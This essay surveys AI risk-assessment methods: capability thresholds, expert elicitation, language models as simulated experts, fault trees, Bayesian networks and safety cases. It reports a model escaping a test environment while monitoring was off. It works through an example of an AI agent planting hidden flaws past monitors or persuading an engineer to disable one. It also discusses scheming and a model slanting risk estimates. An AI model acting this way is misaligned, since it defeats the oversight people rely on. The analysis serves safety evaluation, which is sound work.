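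Neither kind of grade measures how safe a company's models are. SaferAI's team scored whether commitments were present in a document, not whether they were good or whether the company kept them. The scores also become outdated when a company revises its document. For example, Anthropic received its 34% before it adopted the third version of its policy in February 2026.

### Do levels need to be right only near the boundary?

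A defender of levels can accept most of these objections, but would argue that the purpose of a level is to trigger safeguards at the right moment. On this view, it doesn't matter that Critical covers a huge range of danger, or that two "low" risks differ by a factor of ten, if every model on one side of the threshold has adequate safeguards. Errors far from the threshold are harmless, just as a thermostat set to 20 degrees works well even if it can't tell 30 degrees from 40.

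Astra is a fairly good example of a risk level that worked before anyone knew whether the model met it, because OpenAI acted on the possibility. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described only preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold. By then the company had paused its largest run and about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, according to Constantin. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI confirmed the rating two weeks later.

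That kind of caution has a price. Constantin reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. Whether it is worth paying depends on a simple comparison:

act if chance that the model has crossed the line > cost of safeguards ÷ loss that they would prevent

Suppose the extra computing costs $100 million, and the safeguards would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if the model had crossed the threshold. The company should then act once the chance that the model has crossed it exceeds 2%. If the preventable loss were only $200 million, the company should wait until the chance exceeded 50%. So even if levels serve as triggers, someone has to consider likelihood and severity, at least roughly, to decide how much doubt is enough to justify acting. A threshold that describes only an ability doesn't show what they assumed about either.

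Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a harder case. It concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the period before AI assistance, and Anthropic judged that its models had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold serves as an early warning, which is useful only if it comes before the danger. But the case shows that it can be unclear whether a level has been reached even when people agree about the risk.

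METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains why the doubt was hard to settle. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to weigh it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A plausible case that the threshold had been crossed would have been enough to act under a rule that treats it as crossed unless the company can rule that out, but not under a rule that requires positive evidence. Two companies with identical thresholds could therefore reach different decisions in a borderline case if they apply different burdens of proof.

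The defence also assumes that a company knows when a model is near the boundary. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI mistakenly thought its model was far from the boundary. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rapid progress makes such mistakes more likely. If an ability doubles every 4.7 months, a model with half the ability a threshold requires may have a successor that reaches the threshold in under five months.

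The break-in also matters for judging a portfolio of safeguards. OpenAI had two apparent layers of protection, an isolated test environment and a way to monitor its models, but the model got out of the environment while monitoring was switched off. If the company had also built the environment to hold a weaker model, the same underestimate of the model's abilities weakened both layers. Rating each safeguard separately doesn't reveal this kind of common cause.

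## Does structured expert elicitation give better judgements?

Anthropic and METR both called the risk from misaligned models "low", but readers could not tell how large a risk either meant or how sure either was. Structured expert elicitation instead uses a fixed procedure to get numbers and ranges from experts, check them and combine them. Governments and scientists have used it for decades on questions that data alone can't answer, such as the safety of nuclear reactors and the danger from the volcano on Montserrat. Three widely used procedures are Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model.

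### Delphi and IDEA

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts on AI risks using the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing and questions, and each expert answers alone, with a number and written reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and differ, including the reasons given for outlying answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, junior experts need not defer to senior ones.

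Structured expert elicitation takes a long time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round study takes three to four months. It also describes a US assessment of five nuclear power plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi method. Experts first study the question and give a private estimate. They then see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator and give a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to expose ambiguous wording, test arguments and share evidence. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

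For each quantity, an IDEA expert gives four answers:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Under IDEA, experts therefore choose their own limits and then say how confident they are that the true value lies between them. Suppose an expert puts an attacker's chance of success between 30% and 60%, with a best guess of 40%, and is 60% confident in that range. An analyst who wants a 90% range can multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which gives 25% to 70%. This scaling is only a convention, but it makes different experts' ranges comparable.

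### Cooke's test questions

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts answer these alongside the study's main questions. In a study of food-borne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

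For each question, the expert gives three values that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the first interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the last.

Here are three invented experts who each answered ten test questions.

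| Expert | Below the lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

To get the score, the analyst first measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

distance = 2 × number of questions × sum over the four intervals of (observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share))

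For A, each outer interval contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05), or 0.069, and each middle interval contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45), or −0.047. The four terms sum to 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives a distance of 0.89. For B, the outer terms are 0.538 each and the middle terms are −0.162 each, and the same calculation gives a distance of 15.0.

The calibration score estimates the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would end up at least that far away through bad luck. It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for a test this short. A scores 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions, because whole numbers of answers can't match the expected shares exactly. By the same distribution, a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as B only about one time in 500. B's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, so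 B is far too confident.

C scores well on calibration with ranges so wide that they always contain the answer. The classical model therefore also gives an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight. Calibration usually affects the weights more because it varies much more than information does. Even if B's ranges were three times as informative as A's, B would get less than 1% of their combined weight.

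Real experts differ by even more than A and B. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Their *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate. An organisation that relies on one respected specialist is therefore taking a considerable risk.

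### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions that prompted an elicitation, so they validate the method on the test questions. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights winning in at least 42 would be about two in ten million.

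The scores in these contests multiply calibration by information. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights won because their ranges were more informative. Someone planning for a catastrophe may not want to trade calibration for information, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the outcome they should prepare for.

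Other researchers had found a weaker advantage. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions is biased against performance weights, because an expert who did badly on the removed question gains weight in predicting its answer. They also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and earlier published ones. Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both favourable reviews, but the data are public, so critics can check them.

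Asking experts for ranges helps even people who want only a single number. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, far above the true 200. When the analysts combined the experts' whole distributions and took the middle value of the result, they got close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across about 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions equally, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Combining distributions therefore cut the error by 32% and 39%, which Cooke and colleagues report as improvements of 46% and 65%. The 39% is somewhat too high, because the weights came from the same questions used to measure the error.

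The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts think almost impossible. Averaging the distributions instead keeps both possibilities.

For most users, asking experts for ranges and combining them properly brings a larger and less disputed gain than weighting experts by their performance. Performance weights can add to that gain, mainly when a panel contains one outstanding forecaster, but someone must find good test questions. Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

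### From hacking exercises to malware

There is less evidence for IDEA, though earlier research found that its discussion stage made answers more accurate. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate, from benchmark results, how likely a cybercrime group was to develop and deploy malware successfully after breaching a large company with a deceptive email. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance without AI at 25%.

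The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed that the attackers had an AI system that could solve it but nothing harder. The researchers invited 20 experts and seven completed every question, but two had misunderstood what they were being asked. The estimates for the three hardest tasks therefore came from only five people, who had 15 minutes per task.

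They thought the AI models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The Astra models described earlier are almost certainly past that level, so the second range is the relevant one today.

The published answers show what the discussion did. On the easiest task, one expert began at 75% while everyone else was between 25% and 35%. After talking to the others, that expert gave 30%, so the discussion probably cleared up a misunderstanding. On the fourth task it had a less helpful effect. The experts worked in two separate groups, with these results:

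| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The estimates within each group converged, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. If only one group had taken part, its members' agreement would have looked reassuring, and the final average would have been either 58% or 33%.

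Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were much tidier than real attacks, and that few criminals could use AI well. An experiment that gave AI to some attackers and not to others might settle this where more discussion couldn't, and Murray and colleagues recommend such studies.

### Nine models of cyberattack

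Estimating a whole risk takes many more judgements than estimating one step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes the general method, which starts from a baseline without AI and estimates how AI would change each quantity.

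The team used a panel of human experts for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a range and reasons for all 50 estimates, and then revise them after a workshop. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

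The human experts differed in how they handled their own uncertainty. An expert who knows that colleagues disagree might give a wider range, so the team measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This suggests that equally wide ranges from two panellists may not mean the same thing, though it doesn't measure calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

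The experts also disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about attackers and damage grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a figure one third of the baseline the team had supplied, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

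The AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, but the team found that the reductions also came partly from ranges that were too narrow. For example, suppose an attack without AI costs $500,000 in 95% of cases and $20 million in the rest, an average of about $1.5 million. If a simulated expert's estimate for attacks with AI raises the usual cost to $600,000 but omits the $20 million cases, AI appears to cut the average damage by more than half.

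Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics can find the step they disagree with, which critics could not do with a rating of "high". Locating disagreements is a reasonable use for a first attempt.

The malware and ransomware studies also left out Cooke's test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends elicitation with calibration, yet the ransomware model gave all nine experts equal weight. AI should be a good field for test questions, because new benchmark scores and security incidents appear every month. A panel could forecast ten of them and have its calibration scores within a few months.

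Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* said that very few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give meaningful estimates. Some suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but others doubted that generalists could judge whether a particular AI ability would help with a particular step of an attack.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

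Breaking a risk into steps makes each question easier but leaves more answers to combine. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that it would be more accurate to show experts everything a model can do and ask them directly for the likely yearly damage. Krys, who helped build the cyber models, replied that experts in the team's workshops had found narrow questions easier, and that the answers were easier to reconcile. But Krys was not sure that this advantage remained after the team combined all the steps.

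When a model multiplies several estimates, the error in the result depends on whether the individual errors point the same way. Suppose there are ten estimates, each wrong by a factor of 1.2. If all ten are too high, the result is too high by a factor of 6.2 (1.2¹⁰). If each is independently as likely to be too high as too low, most of the errors cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. An expert who generally overrates AI will tend to make errors that point the same way. A cautious team could ask experts for the overall result as well as its components, and investigate if the two answers are far apart.

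GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* came closer to the broad approach. The study asked experts and forecasters about worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, and about a scenario in which AI lets many moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The panel was small, and GovAI warns that the uncertainty is high.

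### Language models as panellists

If AI models could replace human experts, a study that takes months would take hours. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by having language models act as both the panellists and the facilitator of a Delphi study. In most of their tests, five copies of one model played different roles, such as malware analyst and intelligence officer.

Nobody knows the true probability of most cyberattacks, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on figures they could check. They hid an AI system's success rate on one of three cybersecurity benchmarks, gave the panel other systems' results, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. With the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels' estimates had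 a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates.

The panels needed real information to judge accurately. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, and the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks.

The ranges were much worse than the best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, they contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. The panellists had not committed to a particular confidence level, but anyone who treated these ranges as 90% intervals would often be wrong.

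Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the malware study. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of human group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This is only somewhat encouraging, because a model that agrees closely with group A disagrees with group B, and no one knows which group was right.

In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates of ransom payments were far below those of the human experts. The briefing stated that 30% of victims paid and that those who paid gave $550,000. The panels' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who paid. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Human experts can misread questions too, but reconvening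 them a month later to ask again is much harder.

A third test used a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both AI panels estimated about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. The two panels' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after the original study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Repeating a study with new evidence is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI.

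Five copies of one model do not provide five independent judgements. In the ransomware study, estimates from copies of the same model with different roles initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after the facilitator's summary was added to their input. Estimates from different models with the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. An organisation that uses simulated experts should therefore combine several models and report how much their estimates differ, because agreement among copies of one model mostly reflects assumptions already built into that model.

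*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises a worry about circularity, because the systems that estimate the risk belong to the same family as the systems that may cause it. A model trained on optimistic writing about AI would repeat that optimism in all five roles. A very capable model might also recognise that its answers will affect how people regulate AI, and slant those answers. Policymakers may distrust such estimates even when they are accurate. Some workshop participants still wanted simulated experts to be tested properly, because human experts are so scarce.

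Lorenz and Fritz's results support using simulated panels to write a first draft of a large model and to find unclear questions before human experts see them. The results don't support using simulated panels alone to judge rare disasters, which is much harder than predicting one benchmark score from many similar ones. The panels' answers also varied most on open-ended quantities and distant dates.

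### How well have experts forecast AI?

Forecasts of AI's abilities are among the few AI predictions that people can already check. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

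Superforecasters' excellent record on politics and economics, the usual reason for trusting them over AI specialists, did not carry over to AI progress. Cooke's test might have revealed the problem early, because a panel that answered questions about AI every few months would have shifted weight towards the people who were getting them right. But it could not have removed the error completely, because nearly everyone's forecasts were too low, and a weighted average of forecasts that are all too low is also too low.

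Todd's results say much less about catastrophes. A simple breakdown is

chance of catastrophe = chance that AI gains a dangerous ability × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose a forecaster thought in 2025 that AI had a 40% chance of gaining some ability by 2028 and that, if it did, the chance of catastrophe was 1%, for an overall estimate of 0.4%. If the ability has now arrived, the 40% becomes 100% and the overall estimate rises to 1%. But the forecaster's mistake about timing gives no reason to change the 1% chance of catastrophe given the ability, which depends on safeguards, how people use the technology and what AI systems try to do. The true figure could be 0.1% or 10%. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may still forecast wars or accidents badly.

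Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. If one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%, the first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without one, and the second implies 35%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the first expert by a factor of only 2.6. This problem arises because risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would prove them right. The participants in the risk-modelling workshop did not resolve it, but they suggested testing parts of a model instead, for instance by comparing a team's estimates of ordinary cybercrime with actual losses.

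### Are extinction probabilities worth stating?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise claims about AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that some of these numbers should not guide policy. They point out that a trustworthy probability usually comes from past frequencies or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. In their view, a forecaster who says 3% is reporting a personal feeling, and giving it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

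They also argue that a good forecasting record gives little assurance about forecasts of very rare events. The Brier score, the usual way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens the score by 0.01 on average. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.01% exaggerates the risk a hundredfold, but worsens the score by only about 0.0001 on average. A forecaster could make that mistake hundreds of times and still have an excellent record.

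Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a verbal rating expresses the same guess in a form nobody can score. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise and the real figures don't move, its developers know to look for the error. A decision about safeguards also implies some view of how likely the harm is, even if nobody states it.

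The reply is convincing for events that happen often enough to check. It is weaker for extinction, because no one could score a forecast of 3% for accuracy either. Asking for numbers still reveals disagreement that a shared word would hide, as when one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%. But a government need not put the average of the two, about 10%, into a cost-benefit calculation, because that average would mostly reflect who was on the panel.

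Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Following this advice still requires numbers, because someone has to say how wide the range is. For a safety portfolio, an analyst could ask experts for ranges on the steps that evidence can test, such as how often a monitoring system misses a planted attack. The analyst could then check whether the preferred set of methods changes as the untestable probabilities vary across the experts' range. If it doesn't, the funder can choose without settling the disagreement about how likely extinction is.

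## What else can repair or replace a matrix?

A matrix takes an afternoon, but structured elicitation can take months, so few organisations can use it for every risk on their list. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended matrices to AGI companies partly because they are easy to use and explain. They also noted that companies can put catastrophic AI risks in the same table as financial and legal ones, so that safety competes directly with ordinary business for managers' attention.

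Koessler and Schuett acknowledged the faults of matrices, which include accident splitting and the temptation to add up ordinal levels. Someone also has to decide how much money is equivalent to how many deaths, and people will disagree. Koessler and Schuett based their advice on risk management standards and practical benefits, not on tests of whether matrices improve decisions.

The advice holds for decisions where a wrong rating would do little harm and someone is likely to catch it. For example, a company with 40 risks and time to study ten can use a matrix to choose the ten, then check a few of the rest to see whether any should have been included. A matrix can also help decide which risks need a named manager. The advice doesn't apply to dividing a budget among safeguards or deciding whether a set of methods is safe enough. Koessler and Schuett themselves advise using several techniques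 together for new and very uncertain problems.

### Six repairs

Several cheap changes make a matrix more reliable. Each deals with a different fault and leaves something unsolved.

| Repair | Fault it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits for every category, including the top one | Judges read "likely" or "severe" differently, and the top category has no ceiling | Some harms have no natural unit |
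| Logarithmic steps | Risks of very different size share a rating | Many safeguards still produce no visible change |
| Ranges instead of single points | A single cell hides the judges' doubt | People tend to give ranges that are too narrow |
| A separate mark for strength of evidence | A guess looks like a measurement | Judges may disagree about what counts as strong |
| Independent ratings before discussion | Judges follow the first or most senior speaker | All the judges may share a mistake |
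| Written reasons for each cell | Readers can't check a rating | A well-argued rating can still be wrong |

Ranges often show that a rating depends on an unstated choice. In the example matrix for AI risks, a catastrophe is rated "medium" below 5%, "high" from 5% to 15% and "very high" above that. If a panel puts the chance between 3% and 20%, its range spans all three ratings. The organisation must then decide openly whether to base action on the middle or the top of the range.

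The mark for evidence should stay separate from the rating. The tested valve and the panel's guesses described earlier had the same average probability but were based on very different evidence. An organisation may want to fix the valve and pay for research on the panel's risk. If it multiplied each rating by a confidence score, poorly understood risks would move down the list, including many of the worst AI risks.

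Written reasons work best if judges write them before choosing a rating, since someone who has already picked "high" may look only for reasons that fit. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, wrote their reasons first when they rated what governments could do in an AI emergency. For each cell, they recorded how they interpreted the question, what they assumed and which uncertainties might change the answer. A critic can then dispute an assumption instead of just the rating. Written reasons also made it possible to find the three doubtful marks in Dung and Mai's table of alignment methods.

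Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing the likelihood axis with vulnerability for risks whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Nobody knows how likely a foreign government is to steal a company's best model, but the company can test its locks, access rules and alarms. But a company might then spend heavily on a weakness that no one would ever exploit. Koessler and Schuett also allow combining several weighted criteria into one vulnerability score, which brings back the problems of arithmetic on ordinal scales.

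Even a repaired matrix places each risk in a single cell, so it can't show how several safeguards combine to prevent one accident. Showing that requires a model of the accident.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Wisakanto and colleagues adapt to AI, breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to its causes. It joins causes with "and" when all of them are needed and with "or" when any one is enough.

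Suppose an AI agent that writes a company's software might try to plant a hidden flaw. The sabotage succeeds if the agent tries, an automatic monitor misses the attempt, and human review fails. Review fails if nobody looks at the change or if the reviewer is fooled. In this invented example, the chance of one attempt in a year is 5%. The monitor misses 20% of attempts, 20% of changes go unreviewed, and reviewers are fooled 25% of the time.

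chance that review fails = 1 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.40

chance of sabotage = 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.004, or 0.4%

This calculation assumes that the monitor and the reviewer fail independently. A Bayesian network does not need that assumption. It is a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability for each event given its causes. Here, it can show that both the monitor and the reviewer are more likely to miss the flaw when the agent hides it well.

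| | Well hidden (20% of attempts) | Poorly hidden (80%) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses it | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Reviewer is fooled | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Review fails, including unreviewed changes | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Monitor and review both fail | 64% | 1.5% | 14% |

The first three averages are the same as before, but the chance of sabotage rises to 0.7% (0.05 × 0.14). The network also changes how two possible improvements compare.

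| | Fault tree | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40% | 0.70% |
| Review every change | 0.25% | 0.63% |
| Halve the monitor's misses on well-hidden flaws | 0.24% | 0.38% |

The two improvements look almost equally good in the simple fault tree, but in the network a better monitor is far more valuable, because extra reviewers would usually miss the same flaws the monitor missed.

A network can also take in new evidence. If the company discovers that the monitor missed an attempt, the chance that the flaw was well hidden rises from 20% to 80%, since well-hidden flaws account for 16 of the 20 percentage points of misses. The company should also trust its human reviewers less in that case.

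The 5% chance of an attempt is uncertain. If it could be anything from 1% to 20%, the chance of sabotage could be anything from 0.14% to 2.8%, so 0.7% would be a poor basis for declaring the agent safe. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look exact. But the 5% multiplies every result in the network column, so changing it can't change which improvement is better. The ranking depends on how often the monitor and reviewers miss flaws of each kind, which the company can test by planting examples.

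A model's structure can also be wrong. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords. A simple model might give each attempt the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. But attackers learn from their failures, so after 100 failed attempts, the 101st is more likely to succeed than the model predicts.

Missing pathways are harder to fix, because a fault tree contains only the routes that someone thought of. The agent in the example might, for instance, persuade an engineer to switch the monitor off. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates but can't do this with a modern AI model, which may also fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. Koessler and Schuett thought fault trees might be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI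 risks, though they expected variations to be useful.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to widen the search. Their assessors take one feature of an AI system at a time, such as its knowledge of biology or its access to tools, and imagine it at the highest plausible level while holding everything else fixed. They then trace, step by step, how this could lead to harm. They can use results from other tests as evidence for a step. For example, if hostile testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, the assessors would ask how closely the test resembled real use before applying that figure.

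This method deliberately trades depth for breadth, and it can't guarantee that assessors find every danger. It also needs specialists in several fields and access to details that companies often keep secret. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, and that two teams might reach different results. A smaller organisation could start with a bow tie diagram, which puts an accident in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards in between. Koessler and Schuett recommend these diagrams as quick and simple, but caution that they ignore interactions between safeguards.

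### A comparison table without reasons

In an appendix to their case for probabilistic risk assessment in AI, Wisakanto and colleagues use a qualitative grid to rate nine methods of assessing AI risk as high, medium or low on nine criteria. Probabilistic risk assessment gets seven "high" ratings, safety cases come next with three, and frontier safety frameworks get none.

According to a one-line legend, the ratings show how well each method meets each criterion. The table gives no reasons for individual ratings, and there is no sign that anyone outside the team rated the methods. The main text includes detailed criticism of most of the rival methods, which supports some of the ratings. For example, one criticism is that frontier safety frameworks squeeze complex risks into a few broad categories, and the table rates these frameworks "low" for fine detail.

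Other cells are harder to explain. According to the text, model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, can assess broader characteristics than benchmarks. Yet the table rates benchmarks "medium" and evaluations "low" for how much of the threat to society they cover. There may be a good reason, but the table doesn't give it. The text also discusses red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the table has no row for it.

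The choice of criteria matters at least as much. The team chose them for their relevance to mapping threats to society, which its own method was designed to do. A company choosing a method might also care about cost, speed and whether two teams would get the same answer, but the table has no columns for these. Given the limitations the paper describes, probabilistic risk assessment would probably do badly on all three. The team did give its own method a "low" for objectivity. The table therefore fairly summarizes what the team believes, but it provides little independent evidence that the team's method is better.

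### Safety cases

A safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, then divides that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence such as a test result. Because the argument covers the whole system, it can show how safeguards support one another, which a list of separate ratings can't do.

Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

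The conclusion of such an argument depends on both of its parts. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that severe harm requires both abilities, and 99% sure that the model lacks at least one of them. If these judgements are independent, the argument supports about 79% confidence in its conclusion (0.80 × 0.99). Better tests could not raise that above 80%, because the remaining doubt is about whether the tests measure the right thing. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety cases because one faulty step can undermine the whole argument. They also warn that authors may define a system's use so narrowly that the case leaves out awkward dangers.

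In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument claim by claim and doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was trying to hide anything. The parallel is imperfect because the crash was an accident, but it shows that ordinary checks can miss a single change with enormous effects. An AI system with similar access might therefore not need much stealth.

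They also found that Google DeepMind had not provided an analysis of criticality, which is how much depends on the safety case being right. Engineers judge criticality by how severe a possible harm is, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. They demand stronger evidence for more critical systems. For instance, a car's brakes need far more testing than its radio.

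Because that analysis was missing, Barrett and colleagues did their own. They put severity at the highest level because the possible harms included attacks on essential services. Exposure was hard to judge because it was unclear whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Search. They could not assume that people could control the harm, because scheming is hidden by definition. Overall, they rated criticality as high. In aviation or car-making, a similar rating would trigger the strictest requirements, including numerical risk targets and independent evidence.

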